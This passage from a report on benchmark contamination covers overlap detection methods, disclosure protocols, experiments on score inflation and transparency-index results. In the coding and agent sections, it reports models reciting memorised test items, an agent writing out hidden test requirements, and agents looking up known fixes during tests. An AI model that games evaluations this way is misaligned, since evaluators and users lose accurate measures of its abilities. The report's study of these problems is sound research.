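| Quotation | Two sentences from a Charlotte Brontë novel | NarrativeQA, on understanding stories |
| Stock phrase | The numbers from zero to nine, each with its English name | HumanEval |
| Long name | The full name of a Nikon camera lens | A test on filling gaps in product data |

Only the leaked question is a clear reason to distrust a score. An n-gram count treats all four alike.

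Some stock phrases are long enough to count as matches even in a strict search. "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of" is a standard opening for LSAT questions and has 13 words. One web page that contains it is enough to flag every question that begins that way. Such a match still suggests that the training data contains LSAT questions or something like them. Zhang and colleagues think this is worth knowing, though it doesn't show that a particular question leaked.

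Reading-comprehension tests produce the largest false alarms. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, flagged more than 90% of the items in three of these tests. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found a milder form of the same pattern. Nine of its twelve tests had matches for under 0.3% of their items. In the other three, the matches came from the passages that accompany the questions and did not reveal the answers.

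The cleaning step can also create matches. One GPT-3 task was to recover a word from a version with extra symbols inserted. The overlap search ignored symbols, so it matched ordinary words and reported high overlap, even though the training data may not have contained any of the puzzles.

Newer tools address some of these problems. AI2, the nonprofit behind the OLMo models, has released a tool called decon. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes using a modified version. The tool divides each test item into a question, an answer and an optional passage, so a document that copies only the question gets a lower score than one that copies everything. Matches on unusual wording raise the score more than matches on common phrases, and the tool requires a closer match for short items. K2-Horizon's developers also changed the match length for questions from 5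 tokens to 8, so two developers that both use decon may still not get comparable results.

### Copies that matching misses

The same report acknowledges that the tool won't find paraphrased or translated test items. Translation is a growing problem because developers now translate training data in bulk. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a collection of training text translated into 36 languages, warns that translated test items can get past text matching and still inflate scores.

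Because of such misses, even a very strict search doesn't give an upper limit on the number of leaked test items. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes a search of machine-written textbooks that flagged a book for a single shared 13-gram. The paper calls the resulting counts upper bounds because many of the matches are only partial, but it also says the search can't rule out paraphrased leaks. The true number could therefore be lower than the count if most matches are stock phrases, or higher if there are many paraphrases.

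One solution is to accept near matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search engine for trillion-scale text collections that finds similar wording as well as exact wording. Its developers searched a training collection for 2,564 test problems. Exact matching flagged 338 (13.2%), and the softer search flagged another 36 (1.4%), which the developers then read to check whether each match was genuine. The gain is useful but modest, and a search for similar 10-token runs would still miss a thoroughly rewritten question.

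*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough check of the post-training data for NVIDIA's latest models. NVIDIA computes the share of a test question's 8-grams and 13-grams that appear in a training prompt. It also cuts both texts into overlapping 512-byte pieces, converts them into embeddings and records the highest similarity between a piece of the question and a piece of the prompt. For each question, it shortlists the 20 or so most suspicious prompts. If the share of matching n-grams reaches 0.5 or the similarity reaches 0.75, Claude Opus 4.6 compares the texts and rates how serious the overlap is. NVIDIA then removes prompts rated above a set severity.

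This should catch many paraphrases that n-grams miss, while the language model filters out texts that merely share a topic. *TinyGSM* (2023) had found that the embeddings it tried reflected what a math problem was about more than how it worked, so two problems about apples could look alike even if they needed different arithmetic. The result depends on how one commercial model classifies the texts, so another developer using a different model could get a different percentage, and nobody can repeat the check exactly once Anthropic withdraws its model.

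### Which data counts as training data

An overlap figure also depends on which training data the developer searched. OpenAI did not search GPT-4's post-training data, while Alibaba and Writer included theirs. Meta's percentages cover only pretraining data, and it removed exact copies of the test prompts from its post-training data. For Olmo 3, AI2 concentrated on a middle stage of training because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. If so, a search of pretraining data alone misses the text that models are likely to memorize most strongly.

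Developers also have to decide whether a benchmark's official training questions count as overlap. OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the training questions from MATH and GSM8K. This affects how to read the scores even though it isn't overlap with the test, and OpenAI advised readers to treat GPT-4's GSM8K result as partly due to training on that benchmark. AI2, by contrast, removed text that matched any part of a benchmark, including the training questions.

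Overlap is harder to measure in synthetic data, which developers generate with another model, because they can't search that model's training data. *TinyGSM* used OpenAI's models to write 11 million math problems for training smaller models. Its developers never used the GSM8K test questions, but OpenAI's models might have been trained on them and reproduced some. The developers searched the synthetic problems and found 22 that shared a 13-gram with the test.

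A match is even harder to define for the practice tasks used to train AI agents. A model might have to repair a program or configure a server, and it is rewarded for succeeding. *Tmax* (2026) compared the written descriptions of several sets of practice tasks with those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work through a command line. Only one set had any 13-gram overlap, at 0.5% of its tasks. But two descriptions can share no phrase and still call for the same sequence of commands, so low overlap is weak evidence that the agent hasn't practiced the solution.

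For images there may be no text to compare. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the ID codes on tissue slides from cancer patients to calculate the share of test patients who also appeared in the training data. They then did the same for the hospitals and laboratories that supplied the tissue. One benchmark had no patients in common with its own training set, but all of its test slides came from institutions that the training set also covered, so its overlap was 0% by patient and 100% by institution. Institutional overlap matters because staining and scanning differ between institutions, and a model can learn to exploit those differences.

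### Running public code on private data

Zhang and colleagues proposed a protocol that would give developers a common method without making them open their data. It has three steps:

1. Outside researchers publish the test questions, a program that measures the overlap for each question, and a program that combines the results.
2. The developer runs the first program on its private training data.
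3. The developer sends the scores for each question to the researchers, who combine them and publish figures for each test as a whole.

Splitting the work this way means the developer has to run the most compute-intensive step, the search through terabytes of text, only once. If the researchers later want to try a threshold of 50% instead of 80%, they can recalculate from the scores they already have. The program also scores questions and answers separately, so the published figures can distinguish questions that leaked alone from those that leaked with their answers.

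Almost all the developers that discussed the protocol were willing to share scores for individual questions, but without identifying the questions or the matching words. One was willing to share the matching words. Few developers have taken part, and even if all of them did on the usual terms, researchers couldn't separate stock phrases from leaks because they wouldn't see the matching words. They also couldn't check whether the model did better on questions with high overlap, since they wouldn't know which questions those were, so only the developer could calculate a clean-subset score.

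Outsiders also have to trust that the developer ran the program unaltered, on all the data it used for that model. The developer could also make an honest mistake. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the first version of AI2's decon program failed to remove matches with one reading-comprehension benchmark because of an error in preparing the text, and that it processed another incorrectly. If a company with private data made the same mistake, it could report zero overlap in good faith, and outsiders would be unable to detect the error.

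Researchers could catch some failures by including a decoy test made of well-known Wikipedia passages. Almost any large training collection contains these, so a result of zero overlap would show that something had gone wrong. A decoy can't reveal whether a developer ran the program properly but left out one embarrassing dataset. To detect such an omission, an auditor would have to see the data, as IBM has allowed.

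### What open training data allows

When a developer releases its training data, researchers don't have to agree in advance on how to measure overlap. One who thinks 13-grams are too strict can search again with 8-grams, and one who doubts a match can read the document. Xu and colleagues put test items in a middle category when between 20% and 80% of their 50-character snippets appeared in a collection. Outside researchers can examine the matches in these ambiguous cases only if the dataset is public.

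Outsiders can also design a search for a purpose the developer did not anticipate. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) searched all of the training data of the model OLMo 2 for every sentence in a particular dataset, to make sure the model had not seen it. The researchers accepted some false alarms to avoid missing a copy, and recorded every line their program failed to read. A developer that wants a low overlap figure has little reason to search this thoroughly.

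Search engines such as SoftMatcha 2 make checking for overlap more practical. They index a collection once, so a researcher can look up a test question without rescanning terabytes of text. Open data lets other people find the developer's mistakes, though paraphrase and synthetic text remain problems.

### A disclosure form that accepts "unknown"

In August 2026 Angulo and colleagues proposed a broader way to report contamination. They divide it into five types according to what information reaches the model, and point out that each type can persist despite a precaution that works against another.

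| Type | What reaches the model | A precaution that doesn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, including paraphrases and translations | None listed |
| Derivative | The document the item was based on | Keeping the test secret |
| Temporal | The later event that settled the answer | Checking the item's sources |
| Distributional | Many other items with the same pattern | Writing new items after training ends |
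| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Any control on training data |

An n-gram search mainly checks for the direct type, and it finds only close copies. For the distributional type, Angulo and colleagues suggest changing names and numbers in the questions and reporting how much the score changes. A developer can do this without searching any training data.

Their form has four fields for each published score. The first gives results for different parts of the test population, such as common and rare diseases. The second describes the testing software, the number of attempts and the computing budget. The third marks each of the five types as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. The fourth records whether other people can generate new questions by the same procedure.

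Allowing "unknown" is sensible because a hospital that tests a commercial model can't search the model's training data. Anyone who enters "unknown" should say whether they couldn't check, didn't check, or are keeping the answer confidential. Only the last two reasons would usually be believable from a developer that reports overlap with its own data.

The form is weaker on overlap itself because it doesn't require a number. A sample record for a genomics test lists direct contamination as "controlled" because the designers embedded a canary string and did not publish the scored questions with their answers. Those are good precautions, but Google doesn't filter on canary strings, and Anthropic's filters have let one through. Entries are also self-reported, as the paper acknowledges.

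The categories are also difficult to apply consistently. Two outside readers coded 29 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, and agreed on 65% of the entries. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on individual questions ranged from 0 to 0.35. Scores on this scale tend to be low when nearly every document omits the information, as was often the case. But the readers also disagreed about when acquired contamination applied, and a developer filling in the form would have to decide this too.

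### What a useful report would contain

A developer could report overlap usefully without a perfect method. It would need to name the version of each test, list the training stages it searched, and state its matching rule in enough detail for someone else to implement it. It should also say which data it could not search, and give results at several thresholds so that readers don't depend on the one it prefers.

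The entry for a hypothetical 1,000-question test might look like this:

| Part of the report | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Data searched | All pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and practice tasks, after filtering |
| Data not searched | The training data of an outside model that wrote some of the examples |
| Rule | 8-grams, in lower case and without punctuation, with no exemption for common phrases |
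| Questions with any match | 140 |
| Questions with token overlap of at least 20% | 45 |
| Questions with token overlap of at least 80% | 22, of which 15 also had the answer |
| Matches read by a person | 50 of the 140: 9 leaked questions, 41 stock phrases or quotations |
| Search for planted copies | Found 100 of 100 exact copies, 41 of 100 paraphrases and 3 of 100 translations |

Existing reports most often lack the last two rows. Reading a sample of the matches shows how many are harmless. To test the search with planted copies, the developer adds altered and unaltered test questions to a copy of its data and checks how many the search finds. This test would have exposed the error in AI2's first program, and it shows readers how little they can conclude about paraphrases and translations from a low overlap figure.

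The developer should also publish the model's score on the 860 questions without a match, because counting the copies doesn't show how much they raised its score.

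## How much does overlap change benchmark scores?

A model can train on a test question and gain nothing from it, because it could have answered anyway or because it later forgot the copy. The effect on the total score is

inflation = share of the test that overlaps × average gain on the overlapping questions

In the earlier example, 20% of the test was in Model A's training data. If that raised A's accuracy on those questions by 25 percentage points, it added 5 points to A's total score. The same gain on a 1% overlap would add a quarter of a point.

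A developer can count the share of overlapping questions by searching its training data. The gain from overlap is harder to measure, because the overlapping questions may also be easier. Model A answered 95% of them correctly and 70% of the others. Suppose Model B, which trained on none of them, had scored 85% on the same 200 questions and 72% on the rest. Then about 13 points of A's 25-point gap would probably come from the questions being easier, and about 12 from training on them.

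### Inserting test questions on purpose

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing which test questions a model trains on. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* did this in early 2024 with tests including MMLU and SQuAD, and found that adding test questions to the training data could raise scores. Later that year, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues varied the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of training in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*

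They trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They pooled questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which the model picks the most likely ending to a passage. After removing near-duplicates, they left 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted the rest, with their answers, between four and 144 times each. The held-out questions and each group of inserted questions had the same mix of benchmarks, so the groups should have been about equally hard.

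| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added between 6 and 16 points. Bordt and colleagues also tried single copies, which often changed scores by only one or two points, within their margin of error.

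The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the 2022 Chinchilla study found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Developers now usually train for much longer, and the effect of overlap shrinks with longer training. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's score by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but made no detectable difference at 15 times that amount.

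The reason is that models forget. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies in one early stretch of training. After the model trained on five more Chinchilla amounts of new text, even 144 copies gave no measurable advantage. When they repeated old text instead, some of the advantage remained. They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, partway through the training of OLMo-7B. Its scores rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the first 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with newer OLMo 2 models and again found that the gain grew with the number of copies and that the models forgot much of it.

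These results suggest that an old test scattered thinly through the pretraining data may have little effect on scores. But the effect can return after it has faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens. In one version of each model, they put five copies of GSM8K and the programming test MBPP into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end, the copies no longer gave a consistent advantage.

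Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training questions, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning. Neither version was trained on the test questions again, yet the one that had been trained on them earlier was now ahead by 2 to 4 points in almost every comparison. After training on worked solutions, it was ahead only on the inserted tests. After reinforcement learning, it also did somewhat better on related tests it had not been trained on, so part of that gain may have been real improvement. The differences are small, and the error bars don't include variation between training runs. Still, a developer that checked for an effect only after pretraining could miss one in the finished model.

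### When the model has to write out the answer

Bordt and colleagues used multiple-choice tests. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used the MATH benchmark, which requires the model to write a full solution. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing as many as 3,162 copies of the benchmark's 5,000 test problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum.

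The models had memorized text without learning any mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero. Accuracy also fell when they made the models choose words more randomly, because one wrong word can spoil the rest of a memorized solution. For models heavily exposed to the test problems, this added randomness cut scores by a factor of up to 40. But these models were far too small to solve competition problems, and a capable model might need to remember only the key step.

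In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) found gains that did remain after rewording, in the much larger models Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a label and four possible values to fill in. The correct value was arbitrary, so a model that had not seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and tested every task on both versions. This removes any difference in difficulty between seen and unseen tasks.

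Training on the answers raised accuracy to between 3.2 and 10.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Rewording the tasks barely changed this gain, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained after Singh altered the tasks' structure. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' result, because their models had memorized long strings of words, which rewording breaks up, while Singh's had learned which value belonged to which label, and the labels stayed the same. The size of Singh's effect is weak evidence about real benchmarks, because it depends on how strongly Singh applied the extra training.

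Including even a few copies of a benchmark in post-training data can have a large effect on scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports fine-tuning a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples alone. But it averaged 61.2% when fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, so a large amount of good training data raised scores more than including the benchmarks did.

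### Writing the test again

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with and without the test questions in its training data, but they can write new questions of the same kind and see whether its score drops. The score may also drop because the new questions are harder. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) recounts how researchers rebuilt the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2018 and 2019. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones. The ranking of the models stayed the same.

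GSM1k, from Scale AI, was a careful attempt to match difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, with similar numbers of steps and similar-sized answers. They then checked the match in several ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
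- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Almost all versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse, but leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

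The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them in training. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was its only one whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that model. If they are right, readers would have learned little about the best models of 2024 from even a large overlap with GSM8K.

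Memorization can raise scores more on harder tests. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each problem into a small program that produces new versions, with different numbers and wording, and computes their answers. In the November 2026 version of the paper, they tested 16 models of the GPT-5 generation.

| Test | Original problems | New versions | Change in points |
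|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME, hard but less widely used | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both AIME tests. Beyond-AIME is the control for difficulty, since its problems are at least as hard and scores on it did not clearly drop after the same process. Scores dropped twice as much on the older AIME, which has been online longer, as on the newer one. The pattern held when two other language models wrote the new versions.

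This is good evidence of familiarity, but each AIME has only 30 problems, so a drop of 14.2 points is about four problems. People who write competition problems choose numbers that allow a neat solution, and new numbers may remove that solution. A few such problems could account for much of the drop. Cheng and colleagues give a confidence interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points, but it covers the variation between models and not the choice of problems. As a stricter test, they suggest adding a competition newer than every model and checking that its scores don't drop.

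### Whether overlap changes the ranking

Overlap preserves the ranking of models if they all gain about equally from it. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) found this roughly true of 47 public models. It used existing results to compare the models' rankings on original and reworded questions from four tests (GSM8K, MMLU, HellaSwag and the science test ARC). The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means identical, and no model moved more than three places.

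Rewording can change difficulty too. On HellaSwag, models that had not trained on the test scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean model's drop from each other model's drop. They also tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the tests. One of these fell 17 places on GSM8K when Xiao and Cheng scored it on reworded questions, so the method can detect a large unfair advantage.

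The result is more reassuring for comparisons between models of very different ability than for comparisons between the top models. The 47 models range from weak to strong, so their overall order would change little even if several closely ranked models swapped places. They also date from 2024 or earlier, and Xiao and Cheng warn that reinforcement learning can hide memorization from this kind of test.

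Cheng and colleagues found bigger changes among newer models. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place on AIME 2024 to twelfth on the new versions, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. Not every such change is due to overlap. Rankings on the original and new versions agreed less well for GSM8K (a correlation of 0.71) than for AIME 2024 (0.81), although the average GSM8K score hardly changed. When most models score around 95%, tiny differences can reorder them.

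### Comparing full scores with clean-subset scores

In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4's scores on full benchmarks with its scores on only the questions not flagged as overlapping with training data, and concluded that overlap had very little effect overall. According to Bordt and colleagues, Meta estimated in 2024 that overlap raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on PiQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, and 14 on HellaSwag.

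This method takes the least work but protects least against differences in difficulty. Removing the overlapping questions lowers the score if they are easier than the rest, even when the model learned nothing from them, and can hide a real gain if they are harder. The developer could correct for this by testing a second model, one not trained on those questions, on the same two groups, as with Model B. Outsiders can't, because they don't know which questions overlap.

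Sometimes there is no clean subset. Zhang, Kang and colleagues audited tissue-slide benchmarks and found that one public training set contained every patient in the test set of WSI-VQA, a question-answering benchmark.

A supposedly clean subset can also contain questions the model saw in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open base models (models before post-training) on 20 benchmarks. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and had to keep writing after its answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the programming test HumanEval, and in one case copied a typo from the original.

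The paper then recalculated the scores with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

That penalty assumes that ERNIE would have failed every question it could recite. The published figures also allow a different calculation, of its accuracy on the questions it did not recite:

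| Test | Share recited | Full score | Recited questions marked wrong | Only the questions not recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 of 6) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | About 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | About 86% |

On this measure, ERNIE loses at most about five points on any of the three tests. But a model that can recite 80% of a test has probably trained on the rest as well, so the last column is likely too generous. The recitations are very strong evidence that ERNIE trained on these tests, but neither calculation shows how well it would have done without that training.

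### Practicing the type of question

Developers can also prepare a model for a test without training it on any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. A developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions from other sources to its training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best MMLU score. A search of that data for MMLU questions would find nothing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

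They tested 56 base models and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers were beginning to describe such practices in their reports. They then fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones trained with the same computing power. This difference was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

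They correct for this by giving every model the same practice before testing it. They fine-tuned all 56 on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before MMLU, and on about 600,000 math problems before GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. Afterward, θ was small and no longer statistically significant, and the rankings had changed considerably.

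A further experiment suggests that memorized test questions don't explain the newer models' lead. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage when the researchers scored the models by the probability they assigned to each answer's text. The advantage appeared when the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. If the newer models had memorized the answers, they should have been ahead in the original format too.

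Giving models equal practice shows which one has more potential. This helps researchers compare training methods, but it is less useful to someone choosing a finished product, who benefits from the practice a developer has already given it. It also requires a lot of computing power, enough practice material and permission to fine-tune the models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may have no practice material, and that practice on a company's private data could be hard to match.

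### Coding tests and AI agents

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of overlap and partly because of faulty tests. The two problems made each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage when a task's hidden tests require something its description leaves out. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

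OpenAI did not estimate how many points overlap added to the score. If memorization explained all 31 of those successes, it would account for 6.2 points on the 500-task test. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so even an effect of about 3 points would make such progress hard to interpret.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out that OpenAI may also have had a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since overlap can make competitors look better. But OpenAI published examples from its own model alongside those from Anthropic's and Google's. It later withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, too. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Some had tests that rejected correct solutions or accepted incomplete ones, and measuring overlap would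 not have revealed these problems.

Newer coding benchmarks are designed to avoid both problems. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's designers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never added them to the public projects they concern. Lo and Lo made MaxxBench by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated their comparison of the original and changed tasks and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%.

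The paper interprets these drops as a sign that developers have tuned their models to particular benchmarks. The drops could also mean that the changed tasks are harder. The comparison can't rule this out because it has no control like Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less familiar. Kimi's lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5, but the ranking of the two models stayed the same.

The command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, which uses hidden tests to check agents' work, provides more direct evidence. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. These ranges are standard in music teaching, so this example alone proves little. But while working normally, K3.1 Pro wrote out hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi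 K3. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported this behavior, found that K3.1 kept following a remembered rule even after they edited the task to contradict it.

An automatic judge produced the count of nine, and nobody has measured how much this memorization raised the score. An overlap report would help if it covered the hidden tests and the post-training data. It still wouldn't show whether an agent looked up the known fix during the test, a problem that the coding-software company Cursor describes in *Reward hacking coding benchmarks*.

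### When an overlap figure would change a reader's judgment

If the search found every copy, the overlap percentage is the most that direct copying can have added to the score. A model with 1% overlap and a five-point lead would still be ahead if it had failed every overlapping question. If the overlap were 20% and the lead one point, the reader would also need the scores on the questions without overlap.

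A high overlap percentage is a reason to ask for more information, but it doesn't measure how much the overlap raised scores. Kocyigit and Yildirim inserted all of GSM8K into training data five times, an overlap of 100%, and the finished models gained only a few points. The same percentage is more worrying if the copies include answers, appear many times or come late in training, or if the test is short and hard. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so training on two could change the order of the leading models.

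An overlap figure matters much less when the models' scores are far apart, or when the models can solve nearly all the questions, as with GSM8K today. A model with a low overlap figure may still have trained on similar questions, so readers also need its results on new tasks to judge how it will handle unfamiliar work.

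## Has the index changed what companies disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to push companies to disclose more. Scores rose sharply in the second of its three editions and fell most of the way back in the third.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Reports written by the developers | None | 14 | 7 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
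| Lowest and highest scores | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Stanford HAI announced its results in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), but the averages are poor evidence of a decline because each edition covered different companies. The team also changed how it collected answers in 2024 and changed most of the questions in 2025.

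### New disclosures in 2024

For the first edition, the index team searched for information companies had already published. In 2024 it kept the same 100 questions but asked companies to write the reports themselves, which could include previously unpublished information. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, or 233 items in all. These disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise since the first edition. Without them, the average would have been about 44.

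This is the best evidence that the index has influenced companies, because most of them would have had little reason to publish these facts in this format in spring 2024 if Stanford hadn't asked.

For three companies, the comparison between editions is fairly clean, because the team scored the same model on the same questions both times. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 with Jurassic-2, and about half of its 2024 points came from new information. Meta rose from 54 to 60 with Llama 2. OpenAI rose from 48 to 49 with GPT-4, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated content because the tool was inaccurate.

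Some of the new information was valuable. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2. Writer disclosed the kind of training details that few companies had published. It had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and causing 207 tonnes of carbon emissions.

But a point on the index doesn't mean the figures are right. Running 1,024 chips for 74 days takes about 1.8 million chip-hours, but Writer reported 910,000. Perhaps half the chips were idle, or one of the numbers is wrong.

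The largest share of the new information was about labor, meaning the people who write or label training data. Much of it came from companies saying they employed no outside workers for this. The average score on the labor questions rose from 17% to 50%, but the 11 developers that didn't give this answer averaged only 36%. Stability AI was the only developer to disclose both that it used outside workers and what it paid them.

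A few answers contained almost no information. When asked who had created its training data, AI21 Labs replied that most people with internet access live in industrialized countries and are wealthy, younger and male. The index team gave the company no point for this answer.

The 2024 results show that asking companies for information gets them to disclose more, but they are weaker evidence that scoring companies does the same. The eight developers that had also been scored in 2023 averaged 58.3, and the six newcomers averaged 57.5. If low public scores in 2023 had embarrassed companies into disclosing more, the gap should have been larger. In the face recognition study that Bommasani and colleagues took as a model, companies from the first audit did clearly better than those added later.

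This is limited evidence because the newcomers could study the first edition before writing their reports, so it may have influenced them too. All 14 developers also volunteered, and a company that felt no pressure might not have taken part.

### Why the average fell in 2025

The index scored nine companies in both 2024 and 2025. Comparing their scores separates changes at those companies from changes in which companies were included. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives two different scores for Anthropic (43 and 46) and for Meta (28 and 31). The table uses 46 and 31 because only those are consistent with the paper's overall average of 40.69.

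| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of the nine | | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

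The average for these nine companies fell by 6 points. The other 11 points of the 17-point overall drop came from changes in which developers were scored. Five developers from 2024 did not return, including the group behind the open model StarCoder, which had come first with 85. Those five had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

The four newcomers' scores are fair evidence that the industry disclosed little in 2025, but they can't show a decline, because nobody knows what those companies would have scored in 2024.

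Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret. Seven of the nine companies wrote their own reports in both years, and their average score fell by just under 2 points. The index team wrote the 2025 reports for the other two, Anthropic and Mistral, whose scores fell by 21 points on average, though most of that was due to Mistral. The average fell less among the seven largely because IBM's gain offset Meta's loss, and their median change was still −6 points.

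The revised questions affected the scores too. Under the stricter rules, a company could lose points while publishing as much as it had in 2024. It could also gain points from the new credit for explaining why it lacked some information.

According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% for the 2024 edition to 30% for the 2025 edition. All seven that took part in 2025 had done so before. One company declined on the grounds that this type of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three companies with the highest scores all sell mainly to businesses.

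Companies were still willing to cooperate with a rival scorecard, the AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the index's survey for the first time that December.

### Information that companies stopped giving

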